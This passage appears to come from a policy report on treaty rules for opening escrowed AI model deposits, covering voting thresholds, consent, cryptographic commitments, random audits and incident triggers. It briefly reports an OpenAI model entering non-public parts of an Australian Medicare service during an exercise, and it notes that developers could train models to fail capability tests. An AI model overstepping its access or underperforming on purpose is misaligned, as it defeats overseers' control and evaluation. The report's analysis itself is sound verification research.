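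| Same proportion as the Test-Ban Treaty, with neither state voting | 9 to approve | Deposit stays sealed, with 7 in favour |
| Two thirds of all members, and B may vote | 10 to approve | Deposit stays sealed, with 8 in favour |
| Consensus | No objections | Deposit stays sealed, with at least 3 objections |

The uninvolved governments hold the same opinions in every row. More than twice as many support the test as oppose it, yet it fails under four of the seven rules.

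Under a simple majority of all members, the outcome depends on whether B may vote. Letting both states vote helps only B. A's vote against the test has no effect, because eight votes in favour are enough however many members vote against. B's vote counts as one of the eight, although everyone already knew that B supported its own request.

A state without a seat on the council would need all eight votes to come from other states. In MIRI's 15-member draft, the five permanent members of the Security Council would always have seats, so if the parties to a dispute could vote, each of those five could always count on its own vote. A better rule would exclude both parties and require a majority of the remaining members. Here that would be seven of 13, and B would narrowly succeed.

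Raising the threshold by two votes could turn a likely opening into an unlikely one. If each of the 13 uninvolved members independently has a 60% chance of supporting a request, the chance of at least seven votes in favour is about 77%. It falls to 57% for at least eight votes, 35% for nine and 17% for ten. The chance that all 13 agree is about one in 800. These figures cannot predict a real vote, because governments vote in blocs and under pressure from allies.

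### When states will obey only unanimity

A majority decision is useful only if the outvoted states comply with it, and no world government can make them. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; final version 2006) uses this problem to explain why so many international bodies require unanimity.

In their model, a group of states repeatedly votes on whether to take some joint action, which works only if every member takes part. Each state receives a benefit *b* if the action succeeds. For supporters the cost of taking part is lower than *b*, and for opponents it is a higher amount, *c*. An outvoted state can refuse to take part, but the others will then stop cooperating with it in future. It therefore obeys only if

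*c* − *b* ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × *U*

The left side is what the state loses by obeying today. On the right, *U* is the average gain a member expects from each future decision, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives the next decision compared with the present one. A government that expects to lose office soon has a low δ. So does a member of an organisation that rarely votes, because the next decision is far away.

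If δ is too low, outvoted states will break any majority decision. Unanimity still works, because no state has to do something it voted against, but the group acts much less often.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Let *b* be 1, let the cost be 0.2 for supporters and 1.8 for opponents, and let each of 15 states be equally likely to support or oppose an action. The best threshold is then eight votes, and each state gains an average of about 0.084 per decision. An outvoted state loses 0.8, so it will obey only if δ is at least about 0.91. Under unanimity, no state would have to accept an action it opposed, but all 15 would support an action only about once in 33,000 decisions.

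In this model, a somewhat larger majority would not make an unwilling host more cooperative. Raising the threshold from 26 votes to 30, as the Test-Ban Treaty does, makes a state less likely to be outvoted, but a state that is outvoted loses as much as before and is just as tempted to refuse. The extra four votes may still keep out weak requests.

The stakes of a decision matter more. Maggi and Morelli find that, for a middle range of δ, the best arrangement is a majority vote on routine questions and unanimity on sensitive ones. They cite the European Union, which decides most issues by majority but requires unanimity for foreign and security policy. In the numerical example, suppose that releasing a readable copy would harm an outvoted state five times as much as a sealed test, and that requests for release are rare. The state would then accept a majority decision on release only if δ were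 at least about 0.98. Governments with a δ of 0.95 would obey a majority vote for a test but not one for a release.

The model also helps to explain the US-China draft. Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members often want the same things, because cooperation is then worth more to them. The two governments would seldom agree on opening each other's deposits, the stakes would be high and votes might be rare, all of which favours unanimity. Maggi and Morelli also predict that some organisations will start with unanimity and switch to majority voting as they admit more members, but never switch back. Scher and colleagues allow their council to grow but keep the consensus rule, which would become harder to satisfy with every new member.

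The model applies only partly to deposits. It assumes that members are alike and do not know in advance which side of a future question they will be on, but the United States and China could be fairly sure that other states would want to open their deposits more often than, say, Portugal's. It also assumes that nothing happens unless every state takes part, but a custodian that holds the deposit and a working key can carry out a majority decision without A's help. A could still respond by leaving the treaty or putting false records in its next deposit, so the custodian's key would only delay the problem of obedience.

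A majority of the uninvolved members is a reasonable approval rule for sealed tests, provided that the tests reveal so little that a state that loses the vote would stay in the treaty. Releasing a readable copy is a higher-stakes decision, and states may accept only unanimity for it. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) argues for a milder alternative, a majority vote in which members also have a veto. A government with doubts can then vote against a proposal without stopping it. If B asked for a copy of A's weights, the three opponents on the 15-member council could register their objections and still let the majority prevail, but A would certainly use its veto if it kept it.

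## Opening only with the inspected state's agreement

A treaty could also bar the custodian from opening the material without State A's agreement, even if State B requested an opening and the council supported the request. The consensus rule in the US-China draft already gives this protection to the two governments on its council. A consent rule would extend it to every member state, including those with no seat on any council.

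A state that has broken the treaty will usually refuse, so the rule is useful only if refusing has a price.

### What the veto protects

Releasing a readable copy can't be undone, so even a small yearly risk of error adds up over the life of a treaty. If the chance of a mistaken or dishonest release were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). A has the strongest reason to prevent such a release because it would bear most of the loss.

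The veto may also affect whether states join the treaty and deposit material at all. The case for automatic openings assumed that the states worth inspecting had already joined. Suppose that automatic sealed tests would expose nine cheats in ten, but only one in five of the states with advanced AI would accept them. The chance of exposing a cheat among all these states would then be 18%, no better than with a council that approves one request in five. States that join can still protect themselves by depositing as little as the treaty allows. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns may limit verification before the technology does.

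Recent diplomacy between the two leading AI powers has relied on consent. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September 2026 American and Chinese officials proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the American government was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Reciprocity gives a government a reason to agree that is unrelated to guilt. One state might allow a test of its records if the other allowed the same test of its own.

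### A sealed map of North Korea

In 2018 the United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear and missile sites as part of any disarmament deal. North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposed that North Korea commit to a complete declaration at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

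They lay a grid over the country, from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east. With grid lines one minute apart (a sixtieth of a degree), the number of points is

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200

Neighbouring points are roughly a mile apart, and each has its own entry, or leaf, at the bottom of a tree of commitments. North Korea probably had only 100 to 200 sites to declare. For each point without a site, it seals a statement that nothing is there. Each leaf includes a secret random number, as in any commitment to a short file.

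North Korea then computes a new code from the codes of each pair of neighbouring leaves, and repeats this with the new codes until only one is left, called the root. It publishes only the root. Changing a single leaf would change the root, so this one code commits North Korea to the whole map. Philippe and colleagues write that North Korea's diplomats could bring the complete declaration to the talks as a short message on a piece of paper.

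A point's two grid coordinates, written in binary, form an 18-digit number that gives the route from the root to the leaf, with each digit selecting one of two branches. To reveal a site, North Korea hands over the contents of the site's leaf and the 18 codes on the branches not taken. The Americans recompute the codes level by level and check that the result matches the published root. At 256 bits each, the 18 codes total only 576 bytes, and they disclose nothing about any other site.

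North Korea can also reveal one site in stages. The first layer of the leaf gives the type of site, its location and its status. It also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. A second layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and North Korea can keep it sealed until shortly before an inspection.

Each government can propose a hash function, and the combination of the two is secure if either one is. This would be useful to the United States and China, since each might suspect the other of recommending a function with a hidden weakness.

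In the scenario Philippe and colleagues describe, North Korea freezes production, agrees not to move weapons between sites, and invites American inspectors to compare each revealed site with its leaf. Each match makes the rest of the declaration more believable. The Americans would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to choose the order and start with sites already known. A state that controls the order can leave any false entries until last.

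If the Americans suspect a site that North Korea has not yet revealed, they name its coordinates, and North Korea proves whether the site is in the declaration. If it is, both sides plan a later inspection. If it is missing, a special inspection must show that nothing forbidden is happening there. North Korea therefore risks more by omitting a site than by declaring it, since what happens at a declared site stays secret for longer. The Americans would gain little by asking about random points, because only about one in a thousand contains a site, but satellite images would improve their odds.

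The mathematics stops North Korea from changing its declaration but cannot make it open a leaf or admit an inspector. North Korea keeps the sealed information itself, so it could refuse, or claim to have lost the random numbers, and the Americans could learn nothing from the root alone. The talks broke down in 2019 without a full declaration, so the scheme was not tested in the case where it was most needed.

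### Training runs in place of sites

Philippe and colleagues suggest that other agreements could use their escrow, but they do not discuss AI, and they designed the escrow for places that inspectors can visit. Adapting it to a deposit of AI model material requires a substitute for the map, because a training run has no coordinates.

One substitute is a calendar, with a leaf for each data centre on each day. If A declared 80 data centres, a 30-day month would need 2,400 leaves. Each leaf would either record that no large training run took place there that day or identify the run, the number of chips it used and the amount of data it processed. A second layer could hold the codes of that day's checkpoints. North Korea would have declared sites that already existed, but A's training continues, so A would have to publish a new root every month, before it knew which days B would ask about.

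In the running example, A's account implies about 20 days of training on a thousand chips, and B's implies about 39. B could name the data centre and ask A to open the leaf for the thirtieth day, which would reveal one day's work and nothing about the weights. If the leaf records the disputed run, A's own entry contradicts its account. If it records that the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, B can compare this with independent evidence, such as the data centre's power use that day.

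Special inspections, the remedy for a missing entry, work less well for training runs than for sites. If B suspects an undeclared data centre, inspectors can visit it and count the chips. But unlike a weapons site, which generally stays where it is, a finished training run may leave only files that its owner can move or delete. A special inspection could therefore confirm that A had hidden a data centre without establishing what A had trained there.

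The leaves could also represent model versions, with a code for each version's weights replacing the coordinates. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, too many to give each its own leaf, but Philippe and colleagues point to other data structures that do not need an entry for every empty position. B could then ask whether A had declared a particular version. However, B would first need that version's code, perhaps from an informant, and A could change the code by altering one weight. The calendar is harder to evade because A cannot change the date on which its chips were busy.

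### Tests that a state might accept

Because the escrow reveals so little at a time, a state has fewer reasons to refuse. Other techniques could have the same effect. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Tsinghua University, Beijing) that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Harack and colleagues propose running private computations in a data centre that both sides have verified.

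An article in Lawfare argues that confidential computing, the commercial technology behind sealed tests, is probably good enough to begin with. It cites a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined, and says the same approach could work at scale today. But these participants were cooperating, and a rival state with physical access to the machine would be a much harder test of the hardware. A would have a legitimate reason to refuse until the hardware had passed that test.

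A government's consent may depend on whether the companies that own the weights agree. There are signs that these companies would be open to some form of checking. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

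Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification between the United States and China, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how to turn broad goals into specific claims that another country can check. They are cautious about how much intrusion the two governments would accept, and they think finding "mutually acceptable" arrangements will take more research and discussions with public authorities and the industry.

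Both states can accept an arrangement that gives neither a veto over each opening. A could agree to a list of sealed tests when it signed the treaty, with no right to refuse any of them later. This would meet the demand that no government face methods it never accepted, and A could not withdraw its consent just when B had grounds for suspicion. But A would have to judge the risks years in advance, before anyone knew how well the protected computers would withstand new attacks.

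### What a refusal reveals

An inspected state that is complying with the treaty may refuse to open the material because it has other secrets to protect, or because it reasonably distrusts its accuser or the test equipment. But the accuser will naturally suspect that a state that refuses is hiding a violation.

Suppose that B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has broken the treaty, that 95% of violators would refuse a test, and that 40% of compliant states would too. Out of 1,000 states in A's position, 100 would be violators, of which 95 would refuse. Of the 900 compliant states, 360 would refuse. The chance that a refusing state is a violator is therefore

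95 / (95 + 360) ≈ 21%

B's suspicion has roughly doubled, but nearly four in five of the states that refused did nothing wrong.

The number of compliant states that refuse matters most, and it depends on what B asks to see. This table uses invented rates and the same assumptions as before: an initial suspicion of 10% and refusal by 95% of violators.

| Opening requested | Compliant states that refuse | Suspicion after a refusal |
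|---|---|---|
| One leaf of a calendar | 2% | 84% |
| Sealed test on hardware both sides trust | 10% | 51% |
| Sealed test on doubtful hardware | 40% | 21% |
| Readable copy of the weights | 95% | 10% |

Almost any state would refuse to hand over a readable copy, so that refusal reveals nothing. A refusal to open one leaf is much harder to explain innocently, so B would learn more from a modest request than from demanding everything and publicising the refusal.

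Repeated refusals add little evidence if the reason for refusing hasn't changed. If each refusal were independent, a second refusal of the test on doubtful hardware would raise the suspicion from 21% to about 39%. But a compliant state that distrusted the hardware the first time will probably still distrust it a month later. B would do better to fix the hardware or offer a different test, and then see whether A still refuses.

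Agreement can also mislead. With the original figures, which assume that violators seldom bluff, a state that agrees to the test has less than a 1% chance of being a violator before the test begins. If half of violators agreed because they expected to pass, perhaps having stored the forbidden model elsewhere, agreement would lower that chance only from 10% to about 8.5%.

### What a refusal should cost

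These percentages would change if refusing had a price. Let *s* be the harm to A from exposing legitimate secrets in a test, *q* the chance that the test would expose a violation, *p* the punishment for one, and *r* the cost of refusing. A compliant state will agree if

*r* > *s*

but a violator will agree only if

*r* > *s* + *q* × *p*

In an example where *s* is 2, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 10, every state refuses if the penalty for refusing is 1, and B learns nothing. If the penalty is 5, compliant states agree and violators refuse, so a refusal is strong evidence of a breach. If it is 12, violators agree too, and the test exposes nine in ten of them. The penalty for refusing therefore has to exceed the loss from the secrets a test might expose. This is feasible for a sealed test. For a readable copy, *s* might be 100, and a penalty above that would be so severe that A could not realistically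 use its veto.

The main objection to treating refusal as proof of a breach is that real states value their secrets differently, and some would refuse almost regardless of the consequences. Under the original assumptions, such a presumption would be wrong 79% of the time. It would be easier to defend for a single leaf, provided that A could rebut it by other means, as a host can under the managed-access rules for chemical inspections.

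Extra monitoring is a milder consequence and requires no finding of guilt. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to update their register of AI chips at least every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. If a state refuses a test, a deposit treaty could require it to update its register monthly and could station inspectors at its largest data centres. These measures might catch the next violation, but they could not establish what happened in the run that B complained about. A violator that already had the model it wanted might willingly accept the extra monitoring.

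Suspending A's use of the equipment or model would put more pressure on A. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues builds on the principle that what outsiders cannot check should not operate. The treaty's technical staff may forbid a training run if a state does not give them enough access to the data. The state can supervise and log that access, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. Where tracking is not feasible, factories must stop making AI chips until the technical staff accept the monitoring arrangements. Gathering existing chips into declared facilities would let inspectors confirm that any that are unsafe to use are switched off.

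The same principle could apply to a deposit. A could refuse a sealed test, but it would have to switch off the chips running the disputed model until it agreed to one. The council would not have to decide whether A was guilty, and A would have an incentive to propose a test it could accept. Delay would also hurt A more than B.

A switch-off covers chips rather than files, so it would not completely stop A from using the model. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, to remain outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold nine copies of the 140-gigabyte model in the running example. A could keep using the model for small-scale research or intelligence work, but it could not serve millions of customers or start another large training run. Losing that business would make refusal expensive.

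The penalty could also lead B to request a test mainly to shut down a competitor. A suspension should therefore apply only if A refuses a test on the list it accepted when it joined, and should end as soon as A allows the test. A refusal to release a readable copy should carry no penalty, because it is not evidence about A's conduct.

An article in War on the Rocks describes an arrangement in which the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. They would also need to agree what counts as a refusal and what follows from it, including when A never refuses openly. A could spend months asking for clarification, or report that it had lost the random numbers needed to open a leaf. The treaty should set a deadline after which silence, delay or a missing file counts as a refusal.

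## Opening by fixed rule or on independent experts' advice

Except for scheduled audits, every procedure described so far for opening escrowed material begins when one government accuses another. A treaty could instead have the custodian open a deposit when a set date arrives, a lottery selects the deposit, monitoring equipment records something unusual, someone reports an accident, or a panel of independent experts requests the opening.

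### Why governments keep quiet

Suppose State B has good evidence against State A. If B accuses A, it may lose trade, invite a counter-accusation and reveal how much its spies can see. If another state makes the accusation, B benefits without taking those risks. Every other member with the same evidence is in the same position, so each has a reason to wait.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Let each of *N* states gain *v* if anyone accuses A, and let an accusation cost the accuser *k*, which is less than *v*. A state that accuses gets *v* − *k* for certain. A state that stays silent gets *v*, unless all the others stay silent too. If *q* is the chance that any one state stays silent, the two choices are equally good when

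*q*^(*N* − 1) = *k* / *v*

and the chance that nobody accuses A is then

*q*^*N* = (*k* / *v*)^(*N* / (*N* − 1))

If making an accusation harms a state half as much as exposing the violation benefits it, two states that know of the violation will both stay silent 25% of the time. With 40 such states, the chance that all of them stay silent rises to 49%. These figures are only an illustration, because real governments can talk to each other and agree on who will make the accusation, but they show why a larger membership does not by itself produce more accusers.

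When escrowed material is opened routinely, no state has to come forward and accuse another. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. By contrast, no state requested a challenge inspection in the first eight years of the chemical weapons treaty. Routine checks also meant that nobody had to suspect a particular truck when thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

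### Evidence from past treaties

In April 2026 about 60 arms control specialists, young researchers and students spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Two of the resulting studies are relevant to automatic opening. Their data are about weapons and the places that hold them, so the studies apply to deposits of AI material only by analogy.

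Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dated from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. They explain that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and that findings from neutral staff are harder to dismiss as political. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

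For AI, they propose a new organisation that would mainly monitor continuously and visit sites when needed. An anomaly in computing power use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that states don't make formal challenges when a violator has a powerful patron, so verification cannot depend on a state's willingness to accuse. This is plausible, but none of their three published findings includes a count of unused challenges, and they had not finished analysing challenge inspections.

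*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. One of the score's six features is whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them. It has a weight of 1.5, as does the number of stages in a weapon's life that the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, while inspectors' independence and rules on satellite surveillance count for less.

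| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US-Soviet nuclear arms) | 58.7 |
| New START (US-Russian nuclear arms) | 56.8 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |

The Open Skies treaty scored above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons, which Wan and colleagues attribute to its automatic triggers and deep access. They conclude that these two features matter most because they determine whether verification can work when political conditions favour cheating. The scores cannot prove this, because they measure how demanding the rules are on paper and the researchers chose the weights themselves.

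Wan and colleagues find that agreements with many members have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous, and that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. A large treaty whose members are reluctant to accuse one another would benefit most from an automatic rule, but it may also be the least likely to adopt one. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and trigger-based checks to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. For a deposit, this favours an automatic rule limited to shallow openings.

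### Scheduled and random audits

Under a schedule, the custodian might run a sealed test on each deposit once every five years. Advance notice would not help A, because its records are already sealed. When A makes the deposit, it has to decide whether to lie, knowing that a test will come.

The weakness of a schedule is delay. A state that sealed false records just after an audit could use a forbidden model for almost five years, and could leave the treaty before the next audit.

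A lottery removes the safe period. Suppose that each deposit has a 5% chance of being opened each quarter, which averages one opening every five years, as under the schedule. The chance of at least one opening in three years is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the test exposes nine in ten false records, A has about a 41% chance of being exposed within three years, even if nobody suspects A. That is more than double the 18% chance in the earlier example, where a council approved one request in five.

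| Chance of opening each quarter | Chance of at least one opening in three years | Average openings a year among 40 deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 3 |
| 5% | 46% | 8 |
| 10% | 72% | 16 |
| 20% | 93% | 32 |

Drawing deposits more often is a stronger deterrent but gives an attacker more chances to break into the protected computer. A treaty could also combine random draws with scheduled tests. If 5% of deposits were drawn each quarter, about 36% would go five years without being drawn, and a scheduled test could then cover those.

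Both sides must trust the lottery, and commitments let them do so without a neutral referee. A and B each choose a secret whole number from 0 to 19 and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal their choices. If the sum is divisible by 20, the custodian runs the test. For example, choices of 7 and 13 would open the deposit. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result.

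Whoever reveals second will already know the outcome and may refuse to reveal. The treaty should therefore count a refusal by A as a draw that opens the deposit, and a refusal by B as a draw that leaves it sealed.

### Random checks on a working data centre

A design published in August 2026 uses random audits to check what a data centre's AI models are doing. It assumes that rival states will never agree on a chip they both trust, so it keeps their electronics physically separate. All data entering or leaving the building travels along optical fibre, and a splitter with no electronics gives each side a copy.

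The inspecting side keeps a computer inside the building that computes a hash of each outgoing answer. That computer may send out little except the hashes, and the owner checks each message before it leaves. The inspecting side later picks some of the hashes, at random if it wishes. For each one, the owner supplies the original question and the model's weights to a sealed room, where both sides' computers repeat the calculation and release only a signed verdict.

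If a fraction *f* of the answers breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *f* ≈ 3/*n*. Whatever the size of the data centre, the inspecting side can therefore be 95% confident after 300 clean checks that less than 1% of the answers break the rules, and after 10,000 that less than 0.03% do.

The system is at an early stage of development. It suits question-answering better than training, because answering a question is a small, self-contained calculation, while repeating a stretch of training could occupy the whole data centre.

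The same statistics apply to the calendar described earlier, with its 2,400 sealed entries a month. If the 19 extra days of training that B alleges fall in one month and A disguised them as ordinary work, 19 entries are false. If the custodian opens 30 entries at random, there is about a 21% chance that at least one is false. With 300 entries, the chance is about 92%. Even after opening a false entry, the custodian would need outside evidence to recognise it.

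Random checks are thus better at detecting repeated violations than a single one. A bound of 1% would be reassuring if the concern were that A breaks the rules every day, but 1% of 2,400 entries is 24, which is enough to hide all the extra training that B alleges.

### When monitoring equipment raises the alarm

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports, cloud usage patterns, and data that operators volunteer. An anomaly is a mismatch between these sources and a state's declarations. If A's calendar lists a data centre as idle on a day when the grid supplied it at full load, the custodian could open that day's entry without waiting for a complaint.

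The run in the example would be hard to notice this way. A thousand H100 chips draw about 0.7 megawatts at full power, or perhaps 1.4 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. In a 100-megawatt data centre, ordinary changes in customer demand could hide that much. Anomaly triggers suit very large training runs and would do little to enforce a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ operations.

Equipment also raises false alarms. If the network checked 500 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would produce 260 false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a question for the operator, and then to the smallest useful opening, such as one calendar entry. The size of anomaly that should justify a larger opening depends on how much evidence the treaty requires for openings in general.

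### Reports of accidents

Some developers are already legally required to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. These laws cover companies, and neither makes an incident report grounds for opening a model to another government.

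A treaty that used incident reports as triggers would have to fit its deadlines to laws like these. If it gave governments 72 hours from the incident, the American government could miss the deadline while a Californian company was still well within its 15 days to report. The 72 hours should instead start when the government learns of the incident, and the treaty should separately require governments to make companies report quickly.

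A government can learn of an AI incident months after it happens. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) recounts that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The technology news site Information Age reported in November that the Australian government had not learned of it until September.

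Attaching an opening to a report could make such delays worse. Let *k* be what A loses when a report leads to an opening, *d* the chance that others discover an incident A has hidden, and *F* the penalty for hiding it. If A is caught, it suffers both the opening and the penalty. It will therefore report only if

*k* < *d* × (*k* + *F*)

Suppose that *d* is 0.3 and *F* is 10. If a report leads to a sealed test, A loses 2 by reporting the incident and an average of 3.6 by hiding it, so A reports. If a report leads to the release of a readable copy, A loses 100 by reporting and an average of only 33 by hiding the incident, so A hides it. The penalty would have to exceed about 233 for A to report in the second case.

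Even the sealed test discourages reporting when outsiders are unlikely to notice the incident. If *d* is 0.1, A loses 1.2 by hiding the incident and 2 through the test, so it does not report. Yet other governments depend most on A's report for such incidents.

The effect could start inside a company, before any government is involved. Engineers who know that calling an event an "incident" may expose their employer's model to a foreign test have a reason to call it a "malfunction" instead.

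A treaty could reduce the problem by treating reported incidents more lightly than concealed ones. A prompt report might lead only to a check of the logs from the hours around the incident, while an incident that A concealed would allow a full sealed test. In the last example, A would report if its loss from the log check were less than about 1.2. The other parties would have fewer chances to open deposits, but they would learn about accidents that might otherwise stay secret.

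### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to exchange incident reports but have not published rules for exchanging them. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that promised another exchange by the end of November.

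*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed sensible questions that the rules for that exchange should answer: which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what should happen if a government fails to report. It also argued that without reports there would be no record of past cases to show how the risks were changing. A deposit treaty would have to answer the same questions before it could use a report as a trigger.

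US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 17 November EconoTimes reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

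The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it either, though it reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant.

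Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of talks or any rules for the channel. Abiri points out that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

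Even a working private channel would be a poor trigger for opening a deposit, because the custodian would not know what had passed through it. If B said that A had admitted an incident and A denied it, the custodian could not tell who was right. To solve this, A could digitally sign each alert and send the custodian a cryptographic commitment to it. B could later prove what A had sent and when, and the alert would stay private until there was a dispute.

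### The European Union's expert panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, independent experts can prompt an examination of a company's model. The Act applies to companies that offer AI in the European market, so a treaty between states could use it only as an analogy.

The European Commission appointed the Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission (2025) set the panel's size at 60 when it invited applications, and members serve in a personal capacity. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider during their renewable two-year terms, and that their declarations of interest are public.

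Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest rules. The Commission assigns the panel much of its work, but members may decide to prepare an alert at any time, according to the European Commission's *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*.

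The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), part of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. With all 60 seats filled, that is 31 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The alert must include reasons and goes to the AI Office through a secure connection.

The Commission then decides whether to act. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the company. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can demand access to the model through its ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to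 carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though it can challenge the decision in court.

The powers in Articles 90 to 92 began to apply on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. As of early December, the full procedure has applied for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how readily the experts will raise an alert or how companies will respond to a demand for source code.

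Under this procedure, experts who follow the technology issue an alert, and the Commission, a public authority, decides how far to investigate and is accountable for that decision. But the Commission can also ignore the alert. If a treaty gave this decision to a council of governments, a powerful violator's allies could let the alert lapse, just as they could under an approval vote. The Commission also has authority over any company that sells in Europe, while a treaty body would have no comparable power over the United States or China.

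### Staying just inside the rule

A state that knows the trigger can avoid it. Suppose A actually used 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a test follows automatically whenever one run exceeds 10²⁴. A could declare two runs of 8.4 × 10²³ each, with the second starting from the weights the first produced. Neither run would trigger a test, but the final model would be the same. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to all the computing used to produce a model, including its earlier versions.

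Even a limit on computing operations requires a decision about what to count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that researchers disagree on whether a limit should cover only the initial training or also later improvements and use. The proposals they reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

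Any fixed numerical threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁴. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point about procedures, noting that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities advance every 6 to 24 months.

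Frequent revision brings back the problem that the fixed rule was meant to solve. If the council has to approve each new threshold, A's allies can protect A by delaying the revision, without voting on A's deposit. A treaty could avoid this by letting a technical body update the threshold, subject to a blocking vote.

Replacing the number with a test of what the model can do would create other problems. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A trigger based on passing would therefore open many harmless deposits. Small changes in a test's wording can also affect the result, and a developer that knew the questions could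 train its model to get them wrong.

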